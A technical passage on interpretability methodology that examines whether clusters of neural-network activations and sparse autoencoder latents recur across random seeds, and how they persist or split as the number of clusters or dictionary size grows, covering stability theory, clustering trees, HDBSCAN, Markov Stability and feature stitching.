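The runs can be equally good and still disagree if they misplace different images. Suppose a coarse class has two subclasses of equal size, and each run puts 75% of the images in the right cluster. Each run's ARI with the true subclasses is then $(2\times0.75-1)^2=0.25$. If their mistakes are independent, the two runs are both right or both wrong about an image with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$, so the ARI between them is $(2\times0.625-1)^2=0.06$. With 95% of the images in the right cluster, each run's ARI with the true subclasses would be 0.81, and the ARI between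 the runs would be 0.66.

So we would expect low agreement between runs when each run recovers the subclasses poorly. If two runs agreed more than this calculation predicts, both might be grouping the images by something the labels leave out, such as the background.

The number of clusters may also contribute. Nguyen and Kornblith used up to ten times as many clusters as subclasses. One run might split the images of sparrows by pose and another by colour, and each of those clusters would still contain only sparrows. Splitting the sparrows would lower each run's AMI somewhat, but it would lower the agreement between the two runs much more.

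They then shuffled the label hierarchy, assigning subclasses to coarse classes at random, so that one class might combine a bird, a chair and a truck. Clusters now matched the subclasses much better. In the later layers, clusters also agreed much better between runs, and agreement was highest at the layers where they matched the subclasses best. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when the members of a class have little in common, the simplest way to predict the class is to learn separate features for each subclass. With a natural hierarchy, features that all birds share may be enough. Whether a category recurs across networks therefore depends partly on whether the training task required it.

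A case with known answers helps to interpret low scores like these. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how real neurons respond to images or films, then clustered the neurons by the vector of weights learned for each one. For cells from marmoset retinas, which have well-established types, the ARI between training runs was 0.96. For neurons from the visual cortex of mice, they tried 5 to 60 clusters and found no number at which agreement clearly peaked. They concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum.

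The retina result shows that near-perfect recurrence is possible when clear types exist. But it is partly a product of the method, because Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the vectors into clusters. In the mouse data, this term doubled the ARI without producing a peak, and strengthening it further eventually hurt the predictions without improving agreement. The absence of a peak is also weaker evidence than it seems, because interpreting it requires assuming that agreement is highest at the true number of clusters, which the theory of clustering stability calls into question.

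### SAE latents across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

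By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The cosines formed two groups, with most latents having either a close counterpart or a poor one, which gives some justification for the threshold of 0.7.

The share of an average SAE's latents with no counterpart in any other SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that a modest number of extra runs would not eliminate unmatched latents.

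Unmatched latents can still be interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Latents found in more SAEs had higher scores on average, but a good description does not show that a latent will recur. A single run may also miss features that another run would find.

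The training method affects these figures. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input. Longer training raised the overlap, and allowing more active latents lowered it. An older type of SAE, which instead penalises the total strength of the latents, overlapped more. Earlier studies had reported over 90% shared latents for GPT-2 with this type, but their SAEs were also smaller.

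It is also worth checking that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed explains why another team matched latents across neighbouring layers so successfully.

*Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency and that it is achievable. It proposes a score called PW-MCC, which pairs the latents of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs, and it reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is encouraging, but the average doesn't show how many latents recur. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.80, all the latents would pass the 0.7 threshold, but if half the pairs were at 1.0 and the other half at 0.6, only half would pass. Papers should report the distribution of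 similarities as well as the average.

Latents that fail to recur may still describe something that does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) asks whether a missing latent's direction is absent from the new dictionary, or whether the new SAE covers the same part of the space with different directions. For example, one SAE might have latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, while another has

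$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

These three directions are also perpendicular to one another, so both sets can rebuild every vector in the space. But no direction from one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction from the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would give no matches. The paper finds subspaces that recur even though the individual features do not. It also finds that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's output. The low percentages are therefore less of a concern when summarising a layer, but they are still a problem for naming a single latent.

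The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds, but that broader groups of related features may be more consistent. It recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

The training data may matter even more than the seed. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found that the choice of dataset changed the features more than any other setting it compared. Tests that change only the seed may therefore overestimate how well latents would recur on new text.

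### Recurrence as the number of clusters grows

SAE latents recur less often as the dictionary grows. On the same Pythia layer, Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents fell as they added latents and kept everything else the same. An earlier EleutherAI blog post reported that about 53% of features were shared and found the same decline with size. A larger dictionary gives each latent more candidates to match, which should make chance matches more likely, so the decline is unlikely to be an artifact of the matching.

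We can also expect some clusters to recur better than others, because once every clear group has its own cluster, any further clusters must split groups that have no obvious dividing line. If 100 clear groups receive 110 centroids, ten groups get an extra one, and another run may well split a different ten. The 80 or so groups that neither run splits would recur perfectly, but an overall score would partly hide this.

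Rumbelow's results seem to show the opposite, since the matched cosines in her table are slightly higher at 4,934 regions than at 303. But a finer threshold makes the best matches between any two builds more similar even if the boundaries are just as arbitrary, because nearly every activation lies within the threshold of some exemplar in each build. Comparing recurrence across resolutions would require measuring shared members and correcting for chance, or at least comparing the cosines with those from data without clusters.

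### Stable partitions without clusters

Many researchers choose the $K$ at which the clusters recur best. They reason that the method has to split real clusters arbitrarily if $K$ is too large and merge them arbitrarily if it is too small. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this reasoning fails for K-means and similar methods when samples are large.

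They define instability as the expected distance between the partitions from two independent samples. One distance they use is the probability that the partitions treat a random pair of items differently, which is one minus the Rand index. A method is stable if the instability goes to zero as the samples grow. They then prove that a method is stable whenever its objective has a unique best solution on the full distribution:

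1. On a large sample, the method finds a partition whose cost on the full distribution is almost as low as possible.
2. If the best partition is unique, every partition with nearly the lowest cost is close to it.
3. The partitions from two large samples are therefore both close to the best one, so they are close to each other.

None of these steps requires the data to have clusters. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have none, but K-means is stable on them for every $K$ because it has a unique best solution, which is to cut the interval into $K$ equal pieces.

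K-means is unstable when several solutions tie for best. Ben-David and colleagues consider points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with half the points in each. There are obviously two clusters, but if $K=3$, splitting the left interval is exactly as good as splitting the right one, so the result changes from sample to sample. If the right interval has slightly more points, splitting it becomes the unique best solution, and K-means is stable with the wrong number of clusters. They proved that symmetries of this kind cause instability, and *Stability of K-Means Clustering* later showed that for distributions over finitely many points, stability depends only on the number of best solutions.

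Real activations are unlikely to be perfectly symmetric, so with enough data almost any $K$ should be stable in this idealised sense. The test result then depends on the sample size. If the right interval has 51% of the points, a rough calculation suggests that K-means would split it in only about two out of three samples of 1,000 points, so the three clusters would fail the test. With samples of 200,000, it would split the right interval practically every time, and the same clusters would pass.

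The problem also occurs with a single Gaussian cloud, which is closer to real activations. Suppose the cloud has variance 4 along one axis and variance 1 along the other. With $K=2$, cutting a Gaussian in half through its centre lowers the average squared error by $2/\pi\approx0.64$ times the variance in the direction perpendicular to the cut. Cutting across the long axis therefore lowers the error from 5 to 2.45, while cutting across the short axis lowers it only to 4.36. The best cut is unique, so large samples will keep producing the same two halves, with an ARI close to 1.

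If the cloud is round, every cut through the centre is equally good, so each sample produces a different one. In two dimensions, two random cuts have an average ARI of about 0.33. In hundreds of dimensions, two random cuts are almost perpendicular and their ARI is close to 0. Neither cloud contains two clusters, so the difference between an ARI of 1 and one of 0 reflects only the shape of the cloud.

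Activations are much more like the elongated cloud, since one or two directions account for most of the variance in the middle layers of some models. Splitting the activations from such a layer into two clusters could give a perfectly reproducible pair of "concepts" that are only the two ends of a continuous scale. The clusters might even be easy to name, for example as formal and informal text.

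Methods can also be stable because they are rigid. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses several properties to classify methods for separating a network's features. It classifies principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, as stable over repeated runs but not effective at separating concepts. It classifies ordinary SAEs as effective at separating concepts but not stable over repeated runs.

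Stability can be partly defended because real K-means runs get stuck in suboptimal solutions, whereas the theory above assumes that they find the best one. Suppose there are three well-separated groups and $K=4$. If two of the starting centroids fall in the first group, they will usually stay there, and other starts will put the extra centroid in another group. Different seeds then give different partitions even if the best solution is unique. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2012), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, analysed this effect and argued that it can make stability a reasonable guide to the number of clusters. Von Luxburg's overview of clustering stability is therefore less critical of stability than the 2006 paper, and treats instability at large $K$ as more informative than stability at small $K$.

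Keeping the best of many restarts is a good way to find a partition, but it brings K-means closer to the idealised version, which hides the disagreement between starts. A recurrence test should therefore save the result of every restart.

If a cluster recurs over seeds, samples and orders, we can rule out a lucky start, an unusual set of texts or the order of the stream as its cause. Its centroid is also reproducible enough to use in a monitor or an edit. If the cluster does not recur, its membership should not be reported as a fact about the network, although the network may still have structure there. Comparing every run with every other helps to show whether it does. In the two-interval data, the same two partitions recur across runs, while in the round cloud each run produces a new one. If the runs fall into a few repeated partitions, each may correspond to a real way of grouping the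 activations, just as shapes can be grouped by colour or by form, and it is better to report all of them than to pick one.

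## Following clusters from coarse to fine

The long Gaussian cloud in the previous section contains no clusters, yet K-means with $K=2$ splits it into the same two halves on every large sample. With $K=3$, K-means cuts the cloud into three slices along its length, and the middle slice draws equally from both halves. Comparing partitions at different resolutions can therefore reveal an arbitrary boundary that repeated runs at one resolution would not reveal.

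### Labelling what happens between levels

The researcher fixes the layer and the preparation, then follows these steps:

1. Choose a grid of resolutions in advance, for example $K=25, 35, 50, 70, 100, 140$ and 200, where each value is about 1.4 times the last.
2. Cluster the same activations several times at each value, with new random starts every time. Keep the best run for tracking and the others for comparison.
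3. For each pair of successive levels, build the contingency table and compute the containment and Jaccard overlap of every pair of clusters that share members.
4. Label each event with thresholds chosen before looking at the results.
5. Apply the same labels to two runs at the same resolution. This shows how many crossings come from the random starts alone.

One reasonable set of rules, applied in order from the coarse level to the fine one, is:

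| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Persistence | A coarse and a fine cluster have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 |
| Merge | One fine cluster holds at least 90% of each of two or more coarse clusters |
| Crossing | A fine cluster draws at least 20% of its members from each of two or more coarse clusters |
| Clean child | At least 90% of a fine cluster comes from one coarse cluster |
| Split | Two or more clean children together hold at least 90% of a coarse cluster |

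Anything else counts as unclear. Clusters can merge even as $K$ rises, because the runs are independent and a finer run can place its new centroids elsewhere, joining two clusters that a coarser run kept apart.

The numbers in the table are conventions, so it is worth repeating the labelling with slightly different ones. Small clusters also need a minimum count, because 20% of a ten-member cluster is only two activations. If a coarse cluster holds 90% of the data, a random fine cluster would draw about 90% of its members from it and could be mislabelled as a clean child.

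### Three clusters become four

Suppose 300 activations form clusters $A$, $B$ and $C$ at one level and $D$, $E$, $F$ and $G$ at the next.

| | $D$ (120) | $E$ (60) | $F$ (68) | $G$ (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ (120) | 118 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $B$ (100) | 2 | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| $C$ (80) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

$A$ and $D$ share 118 of the 122 activations that belong to either, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.97 and $A$ persists as $D$. $E$ is a clean child of $B$ because all of its members come from $B$. $G$ is a clean child of $C$, with 96% of its members coming from $C$. $F$ crosses because 56% of its members come from $B$ and 44% from $C$.

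Neither $B$ nor $C$ splits cleanly under these rules. $E$ contains only 60% of $B$, and $G$ contains about 63% of $C$. But a core of both $B$ and $C$ stays together, and most of the disagreement is about the 68 activations in $F$. This is evidence against the border between $B$ and $C$, but much weaker evidence against a difference between the two categories.

The crossing is not evidence against $F$ itself. If the data contain four real groups, a partition into three may have split one of them, and $F$ could be that group. Alternatively, the activations may run smoothly from $B$ to $C$, and the extra centroid landed in the middle. The next few levels help distinguish these explanations. If $F$ is a real group, it should persist or split into clean children. If the activations are continuous, its members should scatter into new clusters that also take members from $E$ and $G$.

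### What a forced tree hides

In a tree, each fine cluster has only one parent. If we assign each fine cluster to the parent that supplies most of its members, $D$ goes under $A$, $E$ and $F$ go under $B$, and $G$ goes under $C$. The diagram then shows $B$ splitting in two while $A$ and $C$ continue as single clusters. The 30 members of $C$ that went to $F$ now lie under $B$, and the diagram doesn't show that they came from $C$.

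A summary score would not show much of a problem either. Only 34 of the 300 activations lie under the wrong parent, so the purity is 0.89, but those 34 include more than a third of $C$. *TAFFEL*, a 2011 tool for sorting genes into groups, computes every level independently but then links only the best-matching clusters at adjacent levels. Its diagrams are easy to follow, but such a rule drops the weaker link from $C$ to $F$.

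Other trees are nested from the start. A recursive K-means tree built on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, begins with 64 clusters from a sample of one million centred, unit-length activations. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two then give 2,048 clusters at the bottom.

Some branches are easy to interpret. One of the 64 clusters contains nouns, which divide at the next level into physical things and social or abstract ones. One level further down, the physical things divide into objects and spaces, and the social or abstract ones into groups and concepts. A cluster of verbs divides less neatly, because *is*, *was*, *are* and *be* appear on both sides of its first split.

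The verb cluster may split arbitrarily, or it may split by context rather than by word. Elsewhere in the tree, one top-level cluster leads to separate clusters for *in* after a verb, *in* within medical text and *in* at the start of a sentence. If *is* and *was* divide similarly, both halves of the verb cluster could be meaningful even though they contain the same words. Comparing the sentences in the two halves could test this.

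The noun branch is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that the clusters persist, because recursive splitting always produces nested clusters and cuts every cluster in two whether or not it has two parts. A fairer test would run K-means separately at $K=128$ and $K=256$, then check whether objects, spaces, groups and concepts reappear as clusters and whether their members still come from the original noun cluster. If they do, the hierarchy in the tree is real. If the independent runs instead group abstract nouns with verbs derived from them, then some clusters cross the tree's branches, which recursive splitting cannot reveal.

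### Clustering trees

*Clustering trees* (Zappia and Oshlack, 2018) shows how to draw independent partitions without hiding the crossings. Each row of the diagram is a resolution, each node is a cluster, and each line joins two clusters in neighbouring rows that share members. The accompanying software, clustree, makes a line more transparent when it has a low *in-proportion*, which is the share of the finer cluster's members that come from the coarser cluster, the same quantity as containment. In the example above, $F$ would have two similarly visible lines, with in-proportions of 0.56 from $B$ and 0.44 from $C$.

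A node can therefore have several parents, so the diagram need not be a tree, despite its name. The default layout positions each node using only the strongest line into it. $F$ would be drawn near $B$'s branch, so a reader needs to look at the lines as well as the positions. Filtering out lines with a low in-proportion makes the diagram cleaner, but a threshold above 0.44 would delete the link from $C$ and produce the forced tree again.

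Zappia and Oshlack ran K-means with $K=1$ to 8 on simulated points in 100 dimensions to see what clusters look like when they are not real. One dataset was uniform noise, and the others had between one and four groups of 1,000 points. In the noise and in the single group, new clusters drew points from several parent clusters, and many points switched branches as $K$ rose. With more real groups, clear branches appeared, and the weak lines were mostly confined to certain parts of the diagram.

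They also coloured the nodes by a stability index from the SC3 package, which is higher for clusters that share members with clusters at other resolutions and lower for clusters that appear at high resolutions. In the data with two groups, no cluster scored well, although the diagram had two obvious branches. In the data with four groups, choosing the resolution that contained the highest-scoring cluster could give the wrong answer. Scores for individual clusters are therefore useful, but picking the highest one is a poor way to choose $K$.

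Clusters in measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species are partly stable. One cluster, presumably *Iris setosa*, stays the same from $K=2$ to $K=5$. The other cluster at $K=2$ splits cleanly at $K=3$, probably into the remaining two species. At $K=4$ and $K=5$, new clusters contain members from several parent clusters, so these divisions are probably artificial.

### Measuring lifetimes

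A cluster's *lifetime* is the length of the range of resolutions over which it persists. This length depends on whether $K$ is measured on a linear or logarithmic scale. A cluster that persists from $K=10$ to $K=40$ has a shorter lifetime on a linear scale than one that persists from $K=200$ to $K=400$ (30 versus 200), but a longer lifetime on a logarithmic scale, because $K$ grows by a factor of 4 rather than 2.

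| Scale | $K=10$ to 40 | $K=200$ to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters, $K_2-K_1$ | 30 | 200 |
| Doublings, $\log_2(K_2/K_1)$ | 2 | 1 |

The second lifetime is almost seven times as long as the first if we count clusters, but half as long if we count doublings. I would not call either measure wrong, but the logarithm is usually the better default for K-means, because going from 10 clusters to 20 changes most of the partition, whereas going from 400 to 410 can leave nearly all of it unchanged.

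A third way to measure how long clusters last is by the range of cut heights over which they survive. Ward trees of the activations behind single neurons in an image network provide an example. For one neuron, which responds to apples and to pictures of sport, any cut height between about 16 and 28 gives two clusters, and a cut at 15 gives three. For another neuron, only cuts between about 14 and 17 give two clusters. Both pairs last for a single value of the number of clusters, $K=2$, but the first lasts for about 12 units of height and the second for about 3. This suggests that the first neuron's two groups are better separated, although Ward heights also grow with the number of points, so the comparison is only fair if the two trees contain similar numbers of images.

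HDBSCAN uses yet another scale. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, track each member of a cluster as the distance threshold $\varepsilon$ falls, until the member drops out or the whole cluster splits. The stability of cluster $C$ is then

$$\sigma(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{out}}(x)}-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{in}}(C)}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}(C)$ is the threshold at which $C$ separates from its parent and $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}(x)$ is the threshold at which $x$ leaves $C$. The reciprocal $1/\varepsilon$ stands for density, so dense clusters form at high values of it.

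This formula gives higher scores to clusters with many members, because it adds up each cluster's members' lifetimes, and to dense clusters, because the reciprocal stretches the scale at short distances. Suppose 200 activations form one cluster from $\varepsilon=1$ down to $\varepsilon=0.1$, then split into two clusters of 100 that last until $\varepsilon=0.04$.

| | Range of $\varepsilon$ | Ratio of the thresholds | Stability |
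|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 to 0.1 | 10 | $200\times(10-1)=1{,}800$ |
| Both children together | 0.1 to 0.04 | 2.5 | $200\times(25-10)=3{,}000$ |

HDBSCAN compares the parent's stability with the combined stability of its children, so it would select the two children here. On a logarithmic scale, the parent lasts more than twice as long.

Malzer and Baum (2019) met this problem in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* when clustering about 2,800 pick-up and drop-off points from a ride-sharing service. They wanted to keep groups of four or five points in quiet streets, so they set the minimum cluster size to 4. HDBSCAN then split the busy area around the train station into a very large number of tiny clusters. To prevent this, they set a distance below which clusters cannot split further, 5 metres in one illustration. Activations may need a similar limit, since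 a common word in repetitive text can form a similarly dense region.

A second way to use HDBSCAN is to vary the minimum cluster size. *Clustering without clusters* (2026) does this for electrical recordings of the brain, with minimum sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data. It tracks the number of clusters and the share of points that HDBSCAN labels as noise. If the data contains real groups, HDBSCAN should find more than one cluster over a range of settings, while a continuum should shrink to a single core as more of its points become noise. HDBSCAN suits this test because, unlike K-means, it can return one cluster or none. The study also prevents splits below 0.35 times the median distance between points, since HDBSCAN can otherwise break a nearly one-dimensional curve into many small clusters. For a network's activations, it would be easy to plot the number of clusters and the share of noise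 against the minimum cluster size in the same way.

Sometimes the threshold is part of a network's training. *HiMaCon* (2025) trains a network to turn each robot demonstration into a sequence of vectors, one per time step, and groups consecutive steps into a segment while every pair of their vectors lies within a threshold $\epsilon$. A higher threshold gives longer segments. Training draws a random $\epsilon$ each time and optimizes the vectors to help predict how the current segment ends. Structure at many thresholds is therefore partly a result of the training, so finding it later would not be surprising.

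These segments also may not nest, even though a single threshold controls them. If the vectors turn at a steady rate, with directions at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the method's distance scale, a threshold of 0.15 gives three segments of two steps each. A threshold of 0.25 gives two segments of three steps each, and the boundary between them splits the middle pair. This crossing correctly reflects the lack of natural stopping points in steady movement.

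### Markov Stability

The lifetimes above come from methods that use distances directly, whereas *Markov Stability* uses a random walk. The researcher connects each activation to its nearest neighbours and imagines a walker moving along these connections at random. A group is a good cluster if the walker tends to stay inside it for a long time. The walker stays inside even small groups over short times but leaves them over longer times, so only larger groups then count as clusters.

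Liu and Barahona (2019), in *Graph-based data clustering via multiscale community detection*, score a partition $g$ at time $t$ by

$$r(t,g)=\sum_{C\in g}\ \sum_{i,j\in C}\big(\pi_i P_{ij}(t)-\pi_i\pi_j\big).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of time the walker spends at point $i$, and $P_{ij}(t)$ is the probability of being at $j$ after time $t$ when starting from $i$. The score is the probability that the walker starts and ends in the same cluster, minus the probability of this if the start and end were independent. The method searches for the best partition separately at each $t$, so the partitions need not nest.

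Liu and Barahona tested this on artificial data that divides into three large groups or nine small ones. They varied $t$ from 1 to 1,000 and ran the search 500 times at each value. A robust scale has three signs: the number of clusters stays constant over a range of $t$, the partitions within that range have low variation of information between them, and repeated searches at the same $t$ agree. They found two such ranges. The first two signs measure persistence, and the third measures recurrence.

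PyGenStability, the software from Arnaudon and colleagues, automates this choice. By default, it uses 20 values of $t$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and runs 100 searches at each. It averages the distances between partitions at neighbouring values, finds the ranges where this average is lowest, and picks the value in each range where repeated searches agree best. Arnaudon and colleagues recommend starting with 20 values and adding more for a finer analysis, which seems wise because the default averaging covers only about two neighbouring values.

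One step in the program weakens the test for persistence. If a partition found at one value of $t$ scores better at a second value than the partition found there, the program uses it at both values. This is sensible for finding the best partition, but it means the levels are no longer independent, and part of a plateau may come from copying. Researchers could save the partitions from before this step to see how much of the plateau depends on it.

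A lifetime in $t$ also can't be converted directly into a number of clusters. *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011) tests networks made of groups in which most connections are local and a few are shortcuts. Markov Stability always found these groups, but when it found them depended on the number of shortcuts. Two categories of the same size can therefore appear at different values of $t$ if their activations have different shapes.

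### Counting departures from nesting

The methods so far mostly compare two partitions at a time. Schindler and Barahona (2023), in *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology*, measure how far a whole series departs from nesting. Their *Multiscale Clustering Filtration* goes through the partitions from fine to coarse and links any two items that have shared a cluster so far. If every partition nests in the next, the linked groups at each level are exactly its clusters. A crossing cluster links two coarse clusters and reduces the number of separate groups. The *0-conflict* at level $t$ is

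$$c_0(t)=(\text{number of clusters at } t)-(\text{number of linked groups up to } t),$$

which is also the smallest number of merges that would restore nesting at that level.

In the 300-activation example, $F$ links $B$ to $C$. But the two members of $B$ in $D$ link $A$ to $B$, and the two members of $A$ in $G$ link $A$ to $C$. Everything ends up in one group, so the 0-conflict is $3-1=2$, even though $A$ persists almost perfectly. If we remove those four stray activations, $A$ is separate again and the 0-conflict falls to 1, which reflects the real problem between $B$ and $C$. With 200,000 activations, there will nearly always be a few strays, so it makes sense to set a threshold in advance and remove overlaps smaller than it before counting conflicts.

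Schindler and Barahona also divide the conflict at each level by the number of clusters and average the result over the series. They tested this measure on 200 random 270-node graphs of each type.

| Structure built into the graph | Average 0-conflict |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Three groups at one scale | 0.56 |
| 27, 9 and 3 groups, nested | 0.36 |
| 27, 5 and 3 groups, not nested | 0.68 |

The nested graphs had the lowest value, but it was still well above 0 because the partitions between and below the planted levels were partly arbitrary. Researchers therefore can't tell much from a value of 0.5 about whether a network's concepts form a hierarchy unless they compare it with the value for data that have no hierarchy. The average also depends on the scale for $t$, as lifetimes do.

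Schindler and Barahona ran a more realistic test on two biological datasets, one of 8,569 human pancreas cells of 14 distinct types and one of 8,834 mouse cells that were still developing into different types. The pancreas cells had much less conflict than the developing cells, and one of the partitions that resolved many conflicts was the closest to the known cell types. Among the developing cells, conflicts kept appearing and disappearing, and no partition stood out except a division into two. When Schindler and Barahona replaced the gene measurements with random draws, all the cells were linked by the second level. Activations that vary smoothly would presumably behave like the developing cells.

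A crossing can also be confined to one category. In the pancreas data, much of the conflict at fine resolutions came from the alpha cells, which the method divided first into three clusters and then into two. The biologists who collected the data had found no subtypes among these cells, so the fine divisions were probably arbitrary, but this is no reason to doubt that the alpha cells form a group.

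Comparing only neighbouring levels can miss some conflicts. For example, three items might pair up differently at three successive levels: first 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, then 1 with 3. A second series might start the same way but pair 1 with 2 again at the last level. A diagram of links between neighbouring levels has the same shape for both series, because at each step one pair breaks up and another forms. But a cluster returns only in the second series. Schindler and Barahona's method distinguishes the two. A simple table comparing every level with every other would too, although it can still miss conflicts that depend on the overlap of three partitions at once.

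Because the method collects links from the finest level upwards, noise at the finest levels can leave everything linked and hide what happens at coarser ones. *MCbiF* (Schindler and Barahona, 2025) removes this limitation by calculating the conflicts for every pair of start and end levels. This suits a cluster that is stable over only part of the range, since conflicts at $K=800$ no longer affect the result for $K=50$ to $K=200$.

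### False plateaus

A cluster can seem to persist because of the values of $K$ tested rather than anything in the network. For example, K-means cuts the evenly spread points between 0 and 1 from the previous section into $K$ equal pieces. With $K=2$, 4 and 8, every partition has a border at 0.5, and the partitions nest perfectly. With $K=3$, the middle cluster runs from 0.33 to 0.67, so it crosses that border and doesn't fit inside either cluster from $K=2$.

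A grid that doubles $K$ each time would never include the odd values that expose this border. The borders are unlikely to line up so neatly in hundreds of dimensions, but adding a few values in between is an easy precaution, so the grid at the start of this section multiplies $K$ by about 1.4 instead of 2. A cluster that appears at $K=100$ and $K=200$ might be absent at $K=140$, so a wide gap in the grid should not count as a long lifetime.

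Large clusters can produce a plateau in an overall score. In the 300-activation example, the uncorrected fine-to-coarse Wallace index is 0.88. If $A$ had 1,200 members, with 1,198 of them in $D$ and everything else unchanged, the index would be 0.995. $F$ would still contain members of both $B$ and $C$, but nearly all the pairs would come from $D$. The lifetimes of individual clusters do not have this problem, and plotting them next to the overall score shows which clusters produce a plateau.

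Slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose a cluster of 100 activations loses five of its original members at every level and gains five new ones. Successive versions have a Jaccard overlap of $95/105=0.90$, so every step counts as persistence. After 20 steps, none of the original members remain. To catch this, the researcher can choose a reference level near the middle of the range and require the cluster to have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 with that version at every level.

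Ward trees, HDBSCAN trees and recursive splits like those in the Qwen tree nest their clusters by construction, which is partly why the clusters have long lifetimes. A researcher can still compare these lifetimes with each other, or with lifetimes from the same method on data without clusters, but not with lifetimes from independent runs.

### Reporting partial stability

Even a real category should merge into a larger cluster at the coarse end of the grid and split at the fine end, so how its range of resolutions ends matters more than that it ends. A crossing at either end means the cluster's border is uncertain there, even if its centre is well defined.

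A useful report states the range, the scale, the grid and what happens at each end. For example:

With the layer and preparation fixed, the animals cluster persists from $K=50$ to $K=140$ (1.5 doublings, four grid values). At each value, it has a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 with the version at $K=100$ in at least nine of ten runs. At $K=35$, it merges with the plants cluster. At $K=200$, it splits into two clean children that together hold 94% of it.

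If a cluster is present at the first or last value in the grid, its measured lifetime is a lower limit, and the report should give it as "at least" that value. The report should also give the lifetimes that the same procedure finds in data without clusters.

For a cluster like $B$, whose border moves while its centre stays in place, the researcher can report only the core. Here the core would be the 60 activations in $E$, provided that they also stay together at the next levels. A monitor based on the centroid of this core would be less sensitive to the choice of $K$ than one based on the centroid of all of $B$. The researcher should list the 38 activations in $F$ that came from $B$, and the 30 that came from $C$, as unassigned between the two clusters, so that a later test can check whether they form a separate category.

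## How features change with the size of a learned dictionary

An SAE's dictionary size plays a similar role to $K$ in clustering. A researcher can train SAEs with 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 latents on the same layer and track how each latent changes as the dictionary grows. The relationships are less tidy than those between clusters because an input activates many latents at once, so a latent in a larger dictionary can have several parents in a smaller one, or none. Training also rewards an SAE for using few latents on each input, which shapes the dictionary regardless of the network's own structure.

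### Feature splitting and the hope for true features

The standard example of feature splitting comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. As Leask and colleagues recount, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. This looks like a coarse cluster splitting cleanly into finer ones.

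Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might identify the network's "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). If a canonical set existed and SAEs could find it, the features would stop changing once the dictionary was large enough to hold the whole set.

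Reconstruction error kept falling as the dictionary grew and did not level off at any size tested. Leask and colleagues compared eight GPT-2 SAEs, each twice the size of the one before. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.46 at 12,288 and 1.14 at 98,304. Each doubling reduced the error by less than the previous one, but the final doubling still lowered it by about 6%.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

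A larger SAE could have a lower error because it describes the same things more precisely, or because it covers things that the smaller one leaves out. Leask and colleagues separate the two by *stitching*, which moves latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any direction in the smaller SAE.
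2. If this is below 0.7, call the latent *novel*. Otherwise, call it a *reconstruction latent*.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measure the error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE with a cosine above 0.7. Swap each connected group as a unit, taking out the small SAE's latents and putting in the large SAE's.

The swap is necessary because a reconstruction latent repeats information that the smaller SAE already has. If both SAEs have a base64 latent and the stitched SAE uses both, it adds the base64 direction twice, making that part of the reconstruction too large.

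In the larger of the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE seems to be missing something on inputs where this latent fires, since its error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on them, while the larger one's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

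Leask and colleagues then moved from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 in four doublings. Adding the novel latents and swapping the groups both lowered the error on average, but adding latents increased the number active on each input, while swapping reduced it.

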